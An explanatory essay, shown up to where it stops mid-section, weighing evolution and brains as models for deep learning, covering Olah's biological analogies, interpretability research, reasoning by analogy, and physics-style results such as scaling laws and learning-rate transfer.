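# Evolution and the brain as models for deep learning: the case for and against the comparison

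## What is being compared: training, natural selection and brains

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs without writing out the steps they follow. Engineers choose the layout of a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure sets those numbers from examples. Some of the resulting networks can translate, write software and hold a conversation. Nobody decided in detail how they do these things, so researchers have to work it out afterwards by examining the networks' internal workings.

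Deep learning has two obvious precedents in nature. Natural selection produced eyes and nervous systems without a designer, and experience shapes each animal's brain without anyone setting its connections. Chris Olah, who studies the internal structure of neural networks, thinks the study of deep learning has more in common with biology than with mathematics or physics. Other writers use evolution or the brain to predict what training will produce. Olah and these writers do not all compare the same things, so it helps to describe training, natural selection and brains separately before comparing them.

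### How a network trains

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four components of a deep learning system: an architecture (the network's layout), data, a task and a learning rule. The network's adjustable numbers, called *weights*, start at random values. The task takes the form of a *loss*, a measure of the network's error that training reduces. The usual learning rule is *gradient descent*, which repeatedly shifts the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss.

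A network with only two weights is enough to show one step. It multiplies one input by the first weight and another input by the second, and adds the results. Let the inputs be 2 and 1, the correct answer 6, and the starting weights 1 and 0. The output is 2, which is 4 too low, and if the loss is the square of the error, the loss is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for each weight: −16 for the first and −8 for the second. Raising either weight therefore lowers the loss, and raising the first lowers it twice as fast. Gradient descent moves each weight against its slope, by an amount that depends on a small constant, the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.05 the weights become 1.8 and 0.4, the output becomes 4, and the loss falls from 16 to 4. Another step brings it to 1. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate:

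$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Before any weight changes, the calculation gives a direction of improvement for every weight. A network with billions of weights is trained the same way, except that each step usually uses a small random sample of the data. This version is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

Language models are trained in stages. In *pre-training*, the network reads a very large body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the piece that actually came next. With the usual logarithmic loss, a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of one hundredth gives about 4.6. Developers then train the same weights further by *reward*, using the network's own answers instead of text that people had already written.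 The network writes whole answers, which are scored by human raters, a second network that imitates raters, or a program that checks the result. Gradient steps then make high-scoring answers more probable.

Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training. They attribute the difficulty of understanding training to its complexity, since the four components interact in ways that are hard to follow even with a complete record.

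### Natural selection

Natural selection needs less machinery than one might think. The geneticist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. The different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
3. Parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations.

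The population evolves while these conditions hold. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary. The second condition concerns *fitness*, the expected reproductive success of a variant in its environment, and the third requires fitness to be heritable.

The conditions do not require a particular mechanism of inheritance, so genes are one option among several. They do not require scarcity either. In Lewontin's example, two bacterial strains grow in more broth than they can use, and selection occurs as long as one strain divides faster. He also described test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues in which bare RNA molecules evolved. In the presence of a substance that interferes with copying, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. At those rates, starting from equal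 numbers, the mutant would outnumber the ordinary type by more than a thousand to one after forty minutes.

Selection sorts variants that other processes produce. In animals and plants, these processes are *mutation*, a change in the DNA that often arises as a copying error, and *recombination*, the reshuffling of parental genes as they pass to offspring. Neither process involves working out in advance which change would help.

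Chance also affects the sorting. Suppose that half of a hundred finches have long beaks, and that long-beaked birds leave 10 per cent more offspring than the others. The expected share of long beaks then rises from 50 to about 52.4 per cent in one generation, by the standard formula that *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) applies to finches' beaks. In a population this small, chance can easily wipe out that gain. Biologists call such chance changes *genetic drift*, and over enough generations drift can spread a variant with no advantage through the whole population.

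Development is the step between the genes that parents pass on and the body that lives or dies. Erden (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, stresses that a genome encodes processes that cells carry out, rather than a blueprint. The embryo takes shape as cells respond to one another. In a growing limb, for instance, the precursors of bone and skin come first, and other tissues form around them in response to their signals.

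### Learning within one lifetime

When an animal learns, the changes are largely in its *synapses*, the junctions through which one neuron influences another. Its inherited DNA sequence stays the same. Experience strengthens some synapses, weakens others, and can add or remove them. Growth and learning overlap here, since the developing brain makes more synapses than it keeps and, as Erden notes, prunes the weaker ones. Offspring do not normally inherit what a parent has learned, though in some species they learn some of it by watching.

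Natural selection built the brain that does the learning. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) models evolution and learning as separate steps, with simulated evolution first giving an artificial network an innate structure and ordinary learning following. Evolution had no visible effect on the networks' performance before learning, but it made them learn roughly ten times as fast. The simulation provides little evidence about real animals, but it shows that a network's starting point can strongly affect how it learns without affecting its initial performance. A network whose weights begin at random has no such evolutionary history, so any head start comes from the architecture and learning rule that its engineers chose.

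### Which part corresponds to which

Olah collected possible matches in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), a rough note he described as speculative. Two of his terms recur in this field. A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curve or a dog's head in a picture. A *circuit* is a connected set of features that carries out a recognisable computation. The table lists the main possible matches, each with one difference that is clear without an experiment.

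| Candidate match | What corresponds to what | An obvious difference |
|---|---|---|
| Training as evolution | Weights to genome; low loss to high fitness | One network changes in place, and no population reproduces |
| Training as one animal's learning | Weights to synapses; training data to experience | The animal starts with an evolved brain, the network with random weights |
| Training as embryonic development | The network at successive moments to the stages of an embryo | The embryo has an inherited genome to guide it |
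| Model as organism | Features and circuits to small anatomical structures | The model does not feed itself or reproduce |
| Model as brain | Artificial units to neurons | Researchers can read every weight in the model |
| Model as ecosystem | Features to species competing for niches | A single loss governs all the features |

These comparisons are not consistent with one another. Olah himself matched weights to DNA in one entry and, with a question mark, to the body in another. His only line on development was that following a network through training gives something like developmental anatomy.

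If training corresponds to evolution, then an animal's learning must correspond to something quicker that happens inside the finished network. Olah's example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It took an enormous amount of text to train, but it can often pick up a new task from a handful of examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. If training instead corresponds to an animal's learning, then evolution corresponds to the process that determined the architecture and the learning rule, which is mostly the work of engineers.

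### Four claims in one comparison

Someone who says that deep learning is like evolution, or like a brain, may mean any of these:

- The two processes work alike.
- Their products look alike.
- The same methods of study suit both.
- One can serve to forecast the other.

Each can hold without the others. Spiegelman's RNA evolved by natural selection in the full sense, as elephants did, but it remained a molecule in a tube, so a shared process does not guarantee a similar product. Different processes can also lead to similar products. Engineers designed aeroplane wings, which generate lift as birds' evolved wings do, and Simon and colleagues remark that the theory developed for aircraft also deepened the understanding of how birds fly.

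Methods of study can carry over even between systems that have little in common. Biologists who study how genes switch one another on and off look for motifs, which are small patterns of connections that recur across the network of genes. Olah found the same search useful in artificial networks. It requires only that both systems be graphs of excitation and inhibition, however they arose. The transfer was partial because many of the biologists' tools assume that most possible connections are missing, which is usually not true of artificial networks.

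Forecasts are somewhat independent of the other claims. A forecaster can do well while knowing nothing about mechanism, provided that past cases resemble the new one in whatever drives the outcome. Two processes can also follow the same equation but reach different outcomes because they started differently or ran in different environments. A proof that selection and gradient descent share an equation would therefore support the claim about process but wouldn't show whether the forecast is right.

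### Judging an analogy

The philosopher Mary Hesse sorted the properties in an analogy into three groups, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates by comparing gas molecules to billiard balls. Mass is a shared property (Hesse's "positive analogy") because both have it. Colour is unshared ("negative") because molecules have none. A property is untested ("neutral") if we don't yet know whether both have it, as may be the case for the cross section they present in collisions. The terms go back to Keynes in 1921, according to the same encyclopedia's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*.

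The point of an analogy is that its untested properties suggest what to look for next, but those suggestions can be wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bohr's model of the atom, which succeeded for hydrogen but failed for atoms with more than one electron.

Counting shared properties is not a reliable way to judge an analogy. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments, but nobody would conclude that congruent lines gather in groups because swans of one colour do. Hesse therefore also required that the shared properties include observable ones, that they be causally connected to the property being predicted, and that the other system have every essential property of the better-known one. In her view, the analogy between heat and a flowing fluid failed the last requirement once physicists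 found that heat is not conserved.

Critics find her conditions too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity and guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning too. His argument was good even though he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction to pointed metal. The encyclopedia's entry adds that which differences count as essential depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. Training, for example, has no reproducing population, so any argument that relies on recombination between parents fails. An argument that relies only on many small improvements adding up may still hold.

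### Illustrations and reference classes

One apt resemblance is enough for an illustration, which only has to make an idea easier to grasp. A *reference class* is a set of known cases that a forecaster uses to judge what to expect of a new one, so it needs a stronger basis than a single resemblance.

The standard example comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Beware the 'Inside View'*. In the 1970s he led a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members guessed that they would finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Those figures give what Kahneman calls a baseline prediction, the best guess about a case when one knows only its category. One then adjusts it using particular facts about the case.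 The curriculum took eight more years. Kahneman calls the close match with Fox's figures a fluke and argues for the method on general grounds.

In a 2003 article quoted in *The outside view*, Lovallo and Kahneman describe the procedure as choosing a reference class, finding the spread of outcomes in it, and placing the new case within that spread. Choosing the class is the hard part. *Multitudinous outside views* points out that picking a class means deciding which cases count as similar, which is often the point in dispute. In an interview reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman, deferring to Bent Flyvbjerg of Oxford, suggests picking more than one class and thinking again if they give different forecasts.

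A trained network belongs to at least two reference classes. It belongs with living species, as the product of a long process that kept what worked, and with animal brains, as something that learned from what it encountered. Both classes contain fewer independent cases than they seem to. Fox could think of quite a few separate teams, but all known species share a common ancestry, and for a forecast about human-level intelligence, evolution has so far supplied only one case.

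## The view that deep learning is a subject like biology

Olah uses biology mainly to say what kind of subject deep learning is, and so how people ought to study it, rather than to forecast what networks will do. He made the case most directly in a Twitter thread of 4 June 2022, where he argued that gradient descent is a simple rule that produces intricate structure and behaviour, as evolution did in living things. In his view, people who come to machine learning wanting complex mathematics and clever proofs are looking for the wrong kind of elegance, because the field's elegance is the kind that biologists enjoy.

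Olah came to this view gradually. *On Machine Learning and Programming Languages*, a discussion on a programming forum, quotes a 2015 essay in which he described three competing accounts of deep learning. The first drew on neuroscience, the second concerned how a network's successive layers transform data, and the third treated a network as a statistical model that infers hidden causes. He was then developing the second, which he linked to the theory of programming languages. He also spent years trying to apply topology, the mathematics of properties that survive stretching and bending, but found only occasional use for it inside real networks.

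### The complaint behind the thread

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an informal essay, makes the argument more fully. It responds to a common complaint that deep learning succeeds in a boring way, because engineers get a lower loss by stacking more layers and enlarging the model, without needing elegant ideas. The computer scientist Rich Sutton described this pattern in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argues that general methods with more computing power keep beating methods built on researchers' own insights.

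Olah replies to people who find the training rule dull that the beauty is in what training produces. Zoology is interesting even though Lewontin could state natural selection in three conditions.

The difference in taste leads to different work. A researcher who likes physics might look for a law that relates a model's size to its loss, while a researcher with Olah's taste examines one trained network to find out what a particular neuron responds to.

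### The analogies of 2021

Olah had explored the comparison in detail eight months before the thread, in his note of 2 October 2021, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*. He warned that he was a lay person in biology, that the part on evolution relied on popular books, especially the last chapters of Richard Dawkins's *The Ancestor's Tale*, and that he might have misunderstood something. He also admitted a bias towards work he had taken part in. He expected most of these analogies to be weaker than the known connections between deep learning and physics, which is slightly at odds with what he wrote in the thread.

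An earthworm's body consists of repeated segments, so its genome doesn't have to specify each one separately. Olah compares this with *weight-tying*, in which a network uses the same weights in several places. The standard example is the convolutional network, which slides a small filter across a whole image. A three-by-three-pixel filter has 9 weights. It fits into an image of 100 by 100 pixels at 9,604 positions, so a network with separate weights at each position would need 86,436 weights.

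The comparison suggests that reuse makes complex designs easier to find, and this is true of networks. Olah thinks its main weakness is that engineers usually build reuse into a network, whereas evolution produced segments and symmetry without a designer. He thinks the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, reduces this difference. It applies the same weights at every position in a text, much as an animal's cells share the same DNA, and it learns from data how the positions should influence one another.

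Olah's search for motifs produced two results. One resembles the toggle switch, a gene circuit in which two genes suppress each other and reinforce themselves, so that the cell settles into one of two states. Olah and his colleagues found that detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads in an image network also inhibit each other. That network has no loops, so the pattern runs through successive layers instead of returning to the same units.

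The other result is a motif called equivariance. Detectors for curves at different angles have nearly the same wiring, apart from a rotation, so one description covers them all. Olah says that this can simplify circuits in the early layers by a factor of up to fifty. Both results are easy to check by looking for the motif in the weights. Only the toggle switch supports the analogy with genes, because equivariance comes from the geometry of images and Olah cites no gene network that has it.

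**Genes and neurons with several effects.** Geneticists call a gene *pleiotropic* if it has several unrelated effects. Interpretability researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things. Josh Batson's Stanford lecture *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) includes a neuron that responded to computer code, Chinese, mathematics and the hemlock that killed Socrates. Olah says only that one phenomenon might hold lessons about the other. The comparison can't be used to make predictions yet, because that would require a shared cause. Polysemantic neurons are usually explained by *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. Olah gives no reason to think that a similar shortage causes pleiotropy.

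*Evolvability* is how effectively a species evolves. Olah's example is sexual reproduction, which lets selection act on genes in many combinations. He compares evolvability with *meta-learning*, training a system to get better at learning. The match is poor because machine learning researchers use "meta-learning" for much that biologists would not call evolvability.

Olah therefore wrote a separate entry on what he called fast learning, meaning mechanisms that evolved slowly and let one organism adapt quickly. His examples include brains, the immune system, single cells that learn to avoid a stimulus paired with electric shocks, and holly trees that grow pricklier leaves after animals graze on them. He compared these mechanisms to GPT-3, which can learn from its prompt. One could infer from this that slow optimisation tends to produce fast learners, but researchers had already seen GPT-3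 learn this way when Olah drew the comparison, so it can't count as a successful prediction.

Comparing features to genes or to species comes closest to giving real predictions. If features are like genes, several neurons should come to detect similar things early in training. Later, one should do the job best and the others should shift to different tasks. Olah marked this prediction as a low-confidence guess. If features are like species in an ecosystem, a circuit that duplicates a better one should gradually lose the gradient that maintains it, until training reuses its neurons for something else. Researchers could test both predictions by recording a network's features at intervals during training. The species comparison also raises the question, which Olah left open, of whether larger models have a greater variety of features ("biodiversity") or larger circuits ("megafauna").

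The example that most excited him is less convincing. As language models increased in size, the ability to do basic arithmetic appeared abruptly at about ten billion weights, and he was tempted to explain the jump by one internal strategy displacing another. But developers had trained each model separately, so a difference between a small model and a large one doesn't show that strategies competed inside either. The explanation needs evidence from within a single training run.

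Larger image networks sometimes replace one general feature with several specialised ones. This felt biological to Olah, but he found fault with each of the three biological counterparts he considered. A family tree of species has the right shape, but nothing in it corresponds to the size of the model. Larger ecosystems might support more specialists, though he doubted that they generally do. Whole-genome duplication leaves spare copies of genes that can then diverge, but it begins with a copying event, whereas features seem to split through optimisation alone. His failure to find a match suggests that feeling a resemblance to biology is weak evidence for one.

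### A natural science of networks

The research programme is older than the note. In 2020 Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published *Zoom In*, an article on *mechanistic interpretability*, which explains a trained network by finding the parts and computations inside it. *Zoom In* claims that features are the basic units of a network, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

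The field also had no agreed way to judge whether an explanation was any good. Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter item on the article, reports that deep learning researchers tended to want a benchmark, while those who study how people use computers looked to the methods of their own field. Olah and colleagues instead proposed the standards of natural science, under which researchers would treat a network as biologists treat an organism and make claims about its parts that an experiment could refute. For example, anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do.

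Other researchers were already studying one network in detail, a language model called BERT that Google released in 2018. So many papers examined it that the work became known as BERTology. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) reviewed more than 150 of these studies. Many of them used *probes*, which are small classifiers trained to read some property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a network's internal activity. The results gave a rough anatomy of BERT. For instance, information about word order was strongest in the lower layers, and information about syntax was strongest in the middle ones.

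A probe can, however, find information that the network does not use, or detect the ingredients of a feature rather than the feature itself. Olah gives the example of image networks, which reliably contain a detector for dogs' heads. The layer just before it has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, so a probe trained on that layer will recognise dogs very accurately, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the dog-head detector is already there. Olah's main reason for working from the smallest parts upwards is that someone who starts with a plausible idea about the whole network can nearly always find something that correlates with it.

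In March 2025 a team at Anthropic, where Olah now works, published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a paper on the internal mechanisms of one of the company's models. Olah explained the title in posts that year. He wanted room for research on an individual network, whose results need not all hold for networks in general, and he wanted qualitative observations to count as results. A biologist can spend a career on one species of worm, and a careful description of an organ is a contribution even without a theorem or a record-setting result.

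Batson leads the work on circuits at Anthropic. He trained as a pure mathematician and then worked on genomics and microscopy at a biological research institute. In his lecture he explains the title by saying that interpretability is to networks trained by gradient descent as biology is to living things that evolved. In both cases, a process produces complex things, and one can study them to find out how they work. He contrasts this with a series of papers on the "physics" of language models, which he says treat the models as dynamical systems over the course of training.

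He accepts that a network is "just math all the way through". Multiplying numbers and applying simple functions is a complete description of what a model does. But he objects that nobody can use that description to predict how the model will behave.

### How the framing spread

By 2026 the biological description had reached the general press. MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies 2026* (2026), the magazine's January and February issue, included mechanistic interpretability in its annual list. The same issue carried "The new biologists", a feature by Will Douglas Heaven about researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Heaven writes that a model with 200 billion weights, printed on paper in 14-point type, would cover 46 square miles, roughly the area of San Francisco. He describes the researchers as doing biology or neuroscience on vast living creatures, and he quotes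 Batson calling the work "a biological type of analysis" unlike mathematics or physics.

The comparison became more vivid as it spread. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), Olah asked listeners to imagine that an alien organism with the abilities of neural networks had landed on Earth. He said everyone would want to know how it worked, and he wanted people to be as curious about the networks. Heaven's version has "city-size xenomorphs". The technology site TechSpot then summarised Heaven's feature under the headline *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*.

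This shows how popular the framing has become, but adds little evidence that it is right. Much of the biological language in the feature comes from Batson, whose team first chose the word, and TechSpot repeated the magazine.

The feature also treats growth and evolution as one comparison, although growth happens to an individual and evolution to a population. Batson says there that models are "grown" or "evolved", and Heaven likens training to making a tree grow into a certain shape, where a gardener can steer the growth but can't choose the path of each branch. In his lecture, Batson extends the growth comparison by likening the architecture to a trellis, the data to nutrients and the loss to the sun. He adds that researchers have no real access to how a model grew. That is true if he means that they don't understand the process, but, as Simon and colleagues point out, they can record every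 step of it, which a botanist can't do for a tree.

### What the advice on method is worth

Elegance is a matter of taste, so if Olah enjoys the structure inside neural networks and a mathematician does not, neither is mistaken. Taste does affect what researchers study, and Olah says that a field without settled methods benefits when they follow theirs. But taste can also mislead them. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder has argued that a fondness for elegant theories, string theory in particular, held back fundamental physics. Biological beauty is no safer a guide than mathematical beauty, and researchers guided by either still have to test their ideas.

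The thread also advises researchers to open up individual networks and describe what is there, without waiting for a general theory. This advice can be judged by its results, whether or not networks resemble organisms. Batson gives a good reason to follow it. Image generators used to draw hands with too many fingers. Developers fixed this without finding out why it happened, so it's hard to tell whether the models learned what a hand is or whether the errors have moved to cases that nobody checks. Testing ordinary behaviour will not show which, so someone has to examine the mechanism. He expects the oddities to become subtler as models improve, while people hand over more decisions to them.

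MIT Technology Review describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers asked its model Claude whether bananas are yellow and whether they are red. The researchers expected the model to check both claims against what it had stored about bananas. They found instead that one part of the model supplies the fact that bananas are yellow and another supplies the fact that the sentence "Bananas are yellow" is true. If two such parts can give conflicting results, a model might contradict itself even though no single part is inconsistent.

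Heaven writes that this completely changes what people should expect from such models, but one fact about fruit can't support so broad a conclusion. A naturalist who finds an unusual organ in one specimen learns that such organs exist, but not how common they are. Researchers likewise need to count how often a qualitative result of this kind occurs before treating it as more than an anecdote.

The advice also depends on whether different networks share features. *Zoom In* imagines a world in which every species had cells with entirely different components. Studying cells in general would make little sense, and biologists would concentrate on a few important species. Similarly, if each network had its own features, *Zoom In* argues that interpretability researchers would have to pick a few models that matter to society and "hope they stop changing every year". Models are still changing every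 year or faster; Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 and has since replaced that model several times. A description of one model therefore stays useful only if much of it carries over to the next, or if the method of producing descriptions becomes easy enough to repeat.

Sutton's lesson still applies to researchers who treat deep learning as a subject like biology. Batson's team wanted to break a model's activity down into features, and they spent a few months on clever methods from the rich mathematical literature on the problem. They then found that a very simple method worked better because they could run it on far more data.

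### What the view claims about networks

The central observation of Olah's thread is that a simple rule produces intricate results. This is true of gradient descent and natural selection, but it is also true in mathematics and physics, so it is not enough to make deep learning a subject like biology. The Mandelbrot set, whose boundary shows new detail at every magnification, comes from repeating the step $z \mapsto z^2 + c$. The same short laws of motion and gravity govern a falling apple and the rings of Saturn.

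A better reason for the comparison is that the parts of organisms have functions. Animals have hearts because of what hearts do, whereas the arm of a snowflake is intricate but has no function. Olah makes a similar claim about networks. He says that they contain parts such as detectors for curves or dogs' heads, and that training produced these parts because they helped to lower the loss. This could have been false, because a network might have stored its training examples in a form that could not be divided into parts, or its parts might have had no role that a person could describe.

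Some people expect anything that evolved to lack an understandable structure. *Book Review*, an essay on Uri Alon's textbook about biological circuits, begins with a biologist who used simulated evolution to produce an electronic circuit and took it to an engineer. The engineer refused to analyse it because nobody had designed it to be understandable. The biologist thought that all of biology had this problem, since evolution connects things haphazardly. The reviewer once agreed but changed his mind after reading Alon, who shows that gene circuits reuse a modest number of patterns with identifiable functions. Olah takes his idea of motifs in neural networks from the same book. The evidence from image networks so far supports him, at least for the circuits that he and his colleagues have examined, though they naturally published the ones they could understand. In 2023 Olah conceded that superposition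 had made comparable structure much harder to find in language models.

Comparing deep learning to biology can also be a reason for pessimism about understanding networks. The blog Nintil notes that the two fields share a style of research, but it is far more hopeful about networks than about living things, partly because of how they differ. An artificial network has simple, similar units and a complete wiring diagram, and researchers can run unlimited experiments on it. Cells contain very different molecules, can often be observed only indirectly, and behave differently in a dish than in an organ. The blog's example of progress in biology is the prediction of protein structures, which succeeded through large amounts of data and computation rather than simple laws. If networks were like biology in that respect, people might learn to predict them without ever understanding them.

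Analogies with evolution can also produce more specific expectations, which are easier to judge. A contributor to the online discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* listed several. Training a model on inputs designed to fool it makes it more robust, as exposure to antibiotics makes bacteria resistant. Such models usually perform worse overall, as resistant bacteria are outcompeted by ordinary ones without antibiotics. Both claims about models are broadly correct, but machine learning researchers had established them by experiment before then. The list shows that the analogy can organise known facts, but a forecast made in advance, like Olah's guess about neurons that begin by detecting similar things, would be a harder test.

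The strongest version of this view is that no mathematical theory of deep learning will ever achieve much. Stephen Wolfram, who works on simple programs with complex behaviour, comes close to this position in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* He likens machine learning to adaptive evolution and argues that both involve *computational irreducibility*, meaning that often the only way to learn what a process will do is to run it. He expects shortcuts in some limited cases, but no general science of the traditional mathematical kind.

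The Gradient's *Shape, Symmetries, and Structure* argues instead that mathematics remains as relevant as ever, though its role is changing and it will have to share the field with biology and the social sciences. Mathematicians used to supply guarantees about a model's performance, but they may now do more to explain what experimenters have already observed, as they do in physics.

Olah's own position is closer to The Gradient's than his thread suggests. *Zoom In* says that statements about a small enough circuit become questions of mathematical reasoning. *Interpretability Dreams* compares interpretability with the microscopic theories that explain where the ideal gas law breaks down. It also raises the possibility that every valley in the loss is the "shadow" of some circuit, and that some circuits can form only after simpler ones. If researchers knew which circuits depend on which, how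 much of the network each one occupies and how far each lowers the loss, one theory might explain both the course of training and the regular improvement of larger models. Olah calls the idea speculative, but he is hoping for general laws. A theory of this kind would be built from the biologist's catalogue of parts and would be much more like physics.

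## The view that deep learning will have a physics

Olah hopes that a catalogue of circuits might one day support general laws. Simon and colleagues argue in an April 2026 paper that such laws are already appearing, and that they come more from mathematics and measurement than from the anatomy of networks. They use "theory" to mean laws that predict, with numbers, how training proceeds, what a network comes to represent and how well it performs. They call this theory *learning mechanics*, after classical and statistical mechanics in physics. Gradients move a network through the space of its possible weights much as forces move an object through physical space.

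Proponents of this view are optimistic mainly because nobody has to discover the basic equations. Astronomers had to infer the law of gravity from the movements of planets, whereas engineers write the training rule themselves and can record every step of training. Experiments are also easy to repeat.

Known equations don't guarantee a theory, though. Physicists have had the equations of fluid flow since the nineteenth century and still can't solve them for most turbulent flows. Simon and colleagues use the same example to show what a partial theory can do. An engineer can combine a pipe's diameter with the fluid's speed, density and viscosity into one quantity, the Reynolds number, which predicts whether the flow will be turbulent without tracing its path. They offer five lines of evidence that deep learning will allow similar shortcuts:

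1. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly, as physicists solve the hydrogen atom before turning to larger atoms.
2. Networks become easier to describe as they approach infinite size. The ideal gas law likewise assumes infinitely many molecules but works for the air in a room.
3. Some overall measurements, such as the loss on new data, follow simple formulas.
4. Researchers can work out separately what many *hyperparameters* do. These are settings that engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate and the number of neurons in a layer (its *width*).
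5. Networks of different designs often behave alike. Image generators with quite different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

A chain of two weights shows what an exact solution looks like. The network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, so its overall multiplier is $u = ab$. Let the correct multiplier be $s$ and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(s-u)^2$. If the two weights start equal and the learning rate is very small, gradient descent gives

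$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u)$$

This is the S-shaped curve that biologists use for a population growing towards a limit. Starting from 0.001, a multiplier with a target of 4 reaches half its target at about time 1.0, and one with a target of 1 does so at about time 3.5. A network containing both would therefore learn the stronger pattern first. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that networks with many such weights behave this way under certain starting conditions, if each layer only multiplies and adds.

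Real networks also apply a nonlinear function between layers, which they need for tasks such as recognising a cat. Another family of solvable models keeps the nonlinear function but holds the network's features nearly fixed. Simon and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a general solvable model that avoids both simplifications.

### Scaling laws

The best-known result in the field concerns how the loss on new data falls as networks grow. One might expect it to depend on hundreds of design choices. Within a family of similar architectures, it depends mainly on the number of weights, the amount of data and the amount of computation. When data and computation are plentiful, the formula for the number of weights $N$ is a *power law*:

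$$L(N) = A N^{-\alpha}$$

Researchers find the constants $A$ and $\alpha$ by fitting the formula to trained networks. A fuller version adds a constant for the loss that no network could remove, because text is never perfectly predictable.

With made-up figures, let $\alpha$ be 0.1 and let a network of 10 million weights have a loss of 4. Each tenfold increase in size then multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.1}$, or about 0.79:

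| Number of weights | Loss |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 4.00 |
| 100 million | 3.18 |
| 1 billion | 2.52 |
| 10 billion | 2.00 |

A laboratory could train the three smaller networks, check that their losses lie on a straight line on a log-log plot, and predict the loss of the largest before paying to train it. At the formula's exponent, halving the loss takes about a thousand times as many weights.

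This is a quantitative forecast, which analogies with biology have rarely produced. It is weaker as physics because nobody fully knows why it works. Proposed explanations include the number of dimensions in which the data vary, superposition, and power laws already present in the task. Simon and colleagues regard predicting the exponent in advance as the decisive test, and say that no existing theory can do it reliably across realistic cases. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, the Stanford physicist Surya Ganguli (2026) is somewhat more positive, citing a derivation he co-wrote of the data scaling laws from the statistics of language. He also expects that scaling can be made much more efficient, and points to work on discarding less useful training examples. If engineers can change the curve by choosing better data, its exponent is less like a constant of nature than the word "law" suggests.

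The loss is also an average over many predictions, and a smooth average can hide abrupt changes. The sudden arithmetic ability that excited Olah appeared in models whose loss was falling steadily.

Another regularity concerns the shape of the loss. In the two-weight network of the first section, a learning rate of 0.05 halved the error at every step. In general, a step multiplies the error along a given direction by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The curvature in the example is 10, so at a learning rate of 0.2 the factor is −1 and the error would swing back and forth forever. At any higher rate it would grow. Stability therefore requires a curvature below $2/\eta$.

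When researchers train a large network using all the data at each step, the greatest curvature typically rises until it reaches about $2/\eta$ and then stays there, a pattern known as the *edge of stability*. Theorists can explain the levelling off by oscillations in the steep direction, which push the weights towards flatter regions and so counteract the rise. They are much less able to explain why the curvature rises in the first place.

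### Learning rates that transfer

Engineers usually find a good learning rate by trying several, which takes little compute for a small network and a great deal for a large one. They would like to tune the learning rate on a narrow network and use it on a wide one. This fails with the usual way of setting up a network, because the best learning rate falls as the layers get wider.

The reason is how a neuron adds up its inputs. Suppose it receives $n$ inputs, each of size about 1. Its starting weights are random, so their effects partly cancel, and weights of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ keep the total near 1 at any width. The changes from a training step don't cancel this way, because the gradient moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. If each weight moves by 0.001, the total can change by about 0.26 with 256 inputs, but by about 4.1 with 4,096, which is several times the original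 total.

The solution is to hold constant how much one step changes each neuron's activity, and to calculate the learning rate that achieves this. Simon and colleagues write the rate as

$$\eta = \eta_0 \cdot \text{width}^{\,c}$$

Engineers find $\eta_0$ by experiment on a narrow network and take the exponent $c$ from theory. Adam is a common variant of gradient descent that moves every weight by roughly the learning rate. In the inner layers of a network trained with Adam, $c$ is −1, so if the best rate at width 256 is 0.004, the predicted rate at width 4,096, sixteen times as wide, is 0.00025. Similar calculations set the starting weights and the rates for the other layers. The complete recipe is called the *maximal update parameterisation*.

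Researchers choose the exponents by studying what happens as the network's width goes to infinity. Most combinations make the network's activity explode or stop it from learning. With the rest, either the features stay at their random starting values while the output changes, or the features change too. Most tasks require the network to learn features, so the recommended exponents are those that allow it.

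Yang and colleagues tested the recipe in 2022 on transformers of several widths, trained on Wikipedia text. With the usual set-up, the best learning rate fell as the networks widened, but with the new one, the best value of $\eta_0$ hardly changed.

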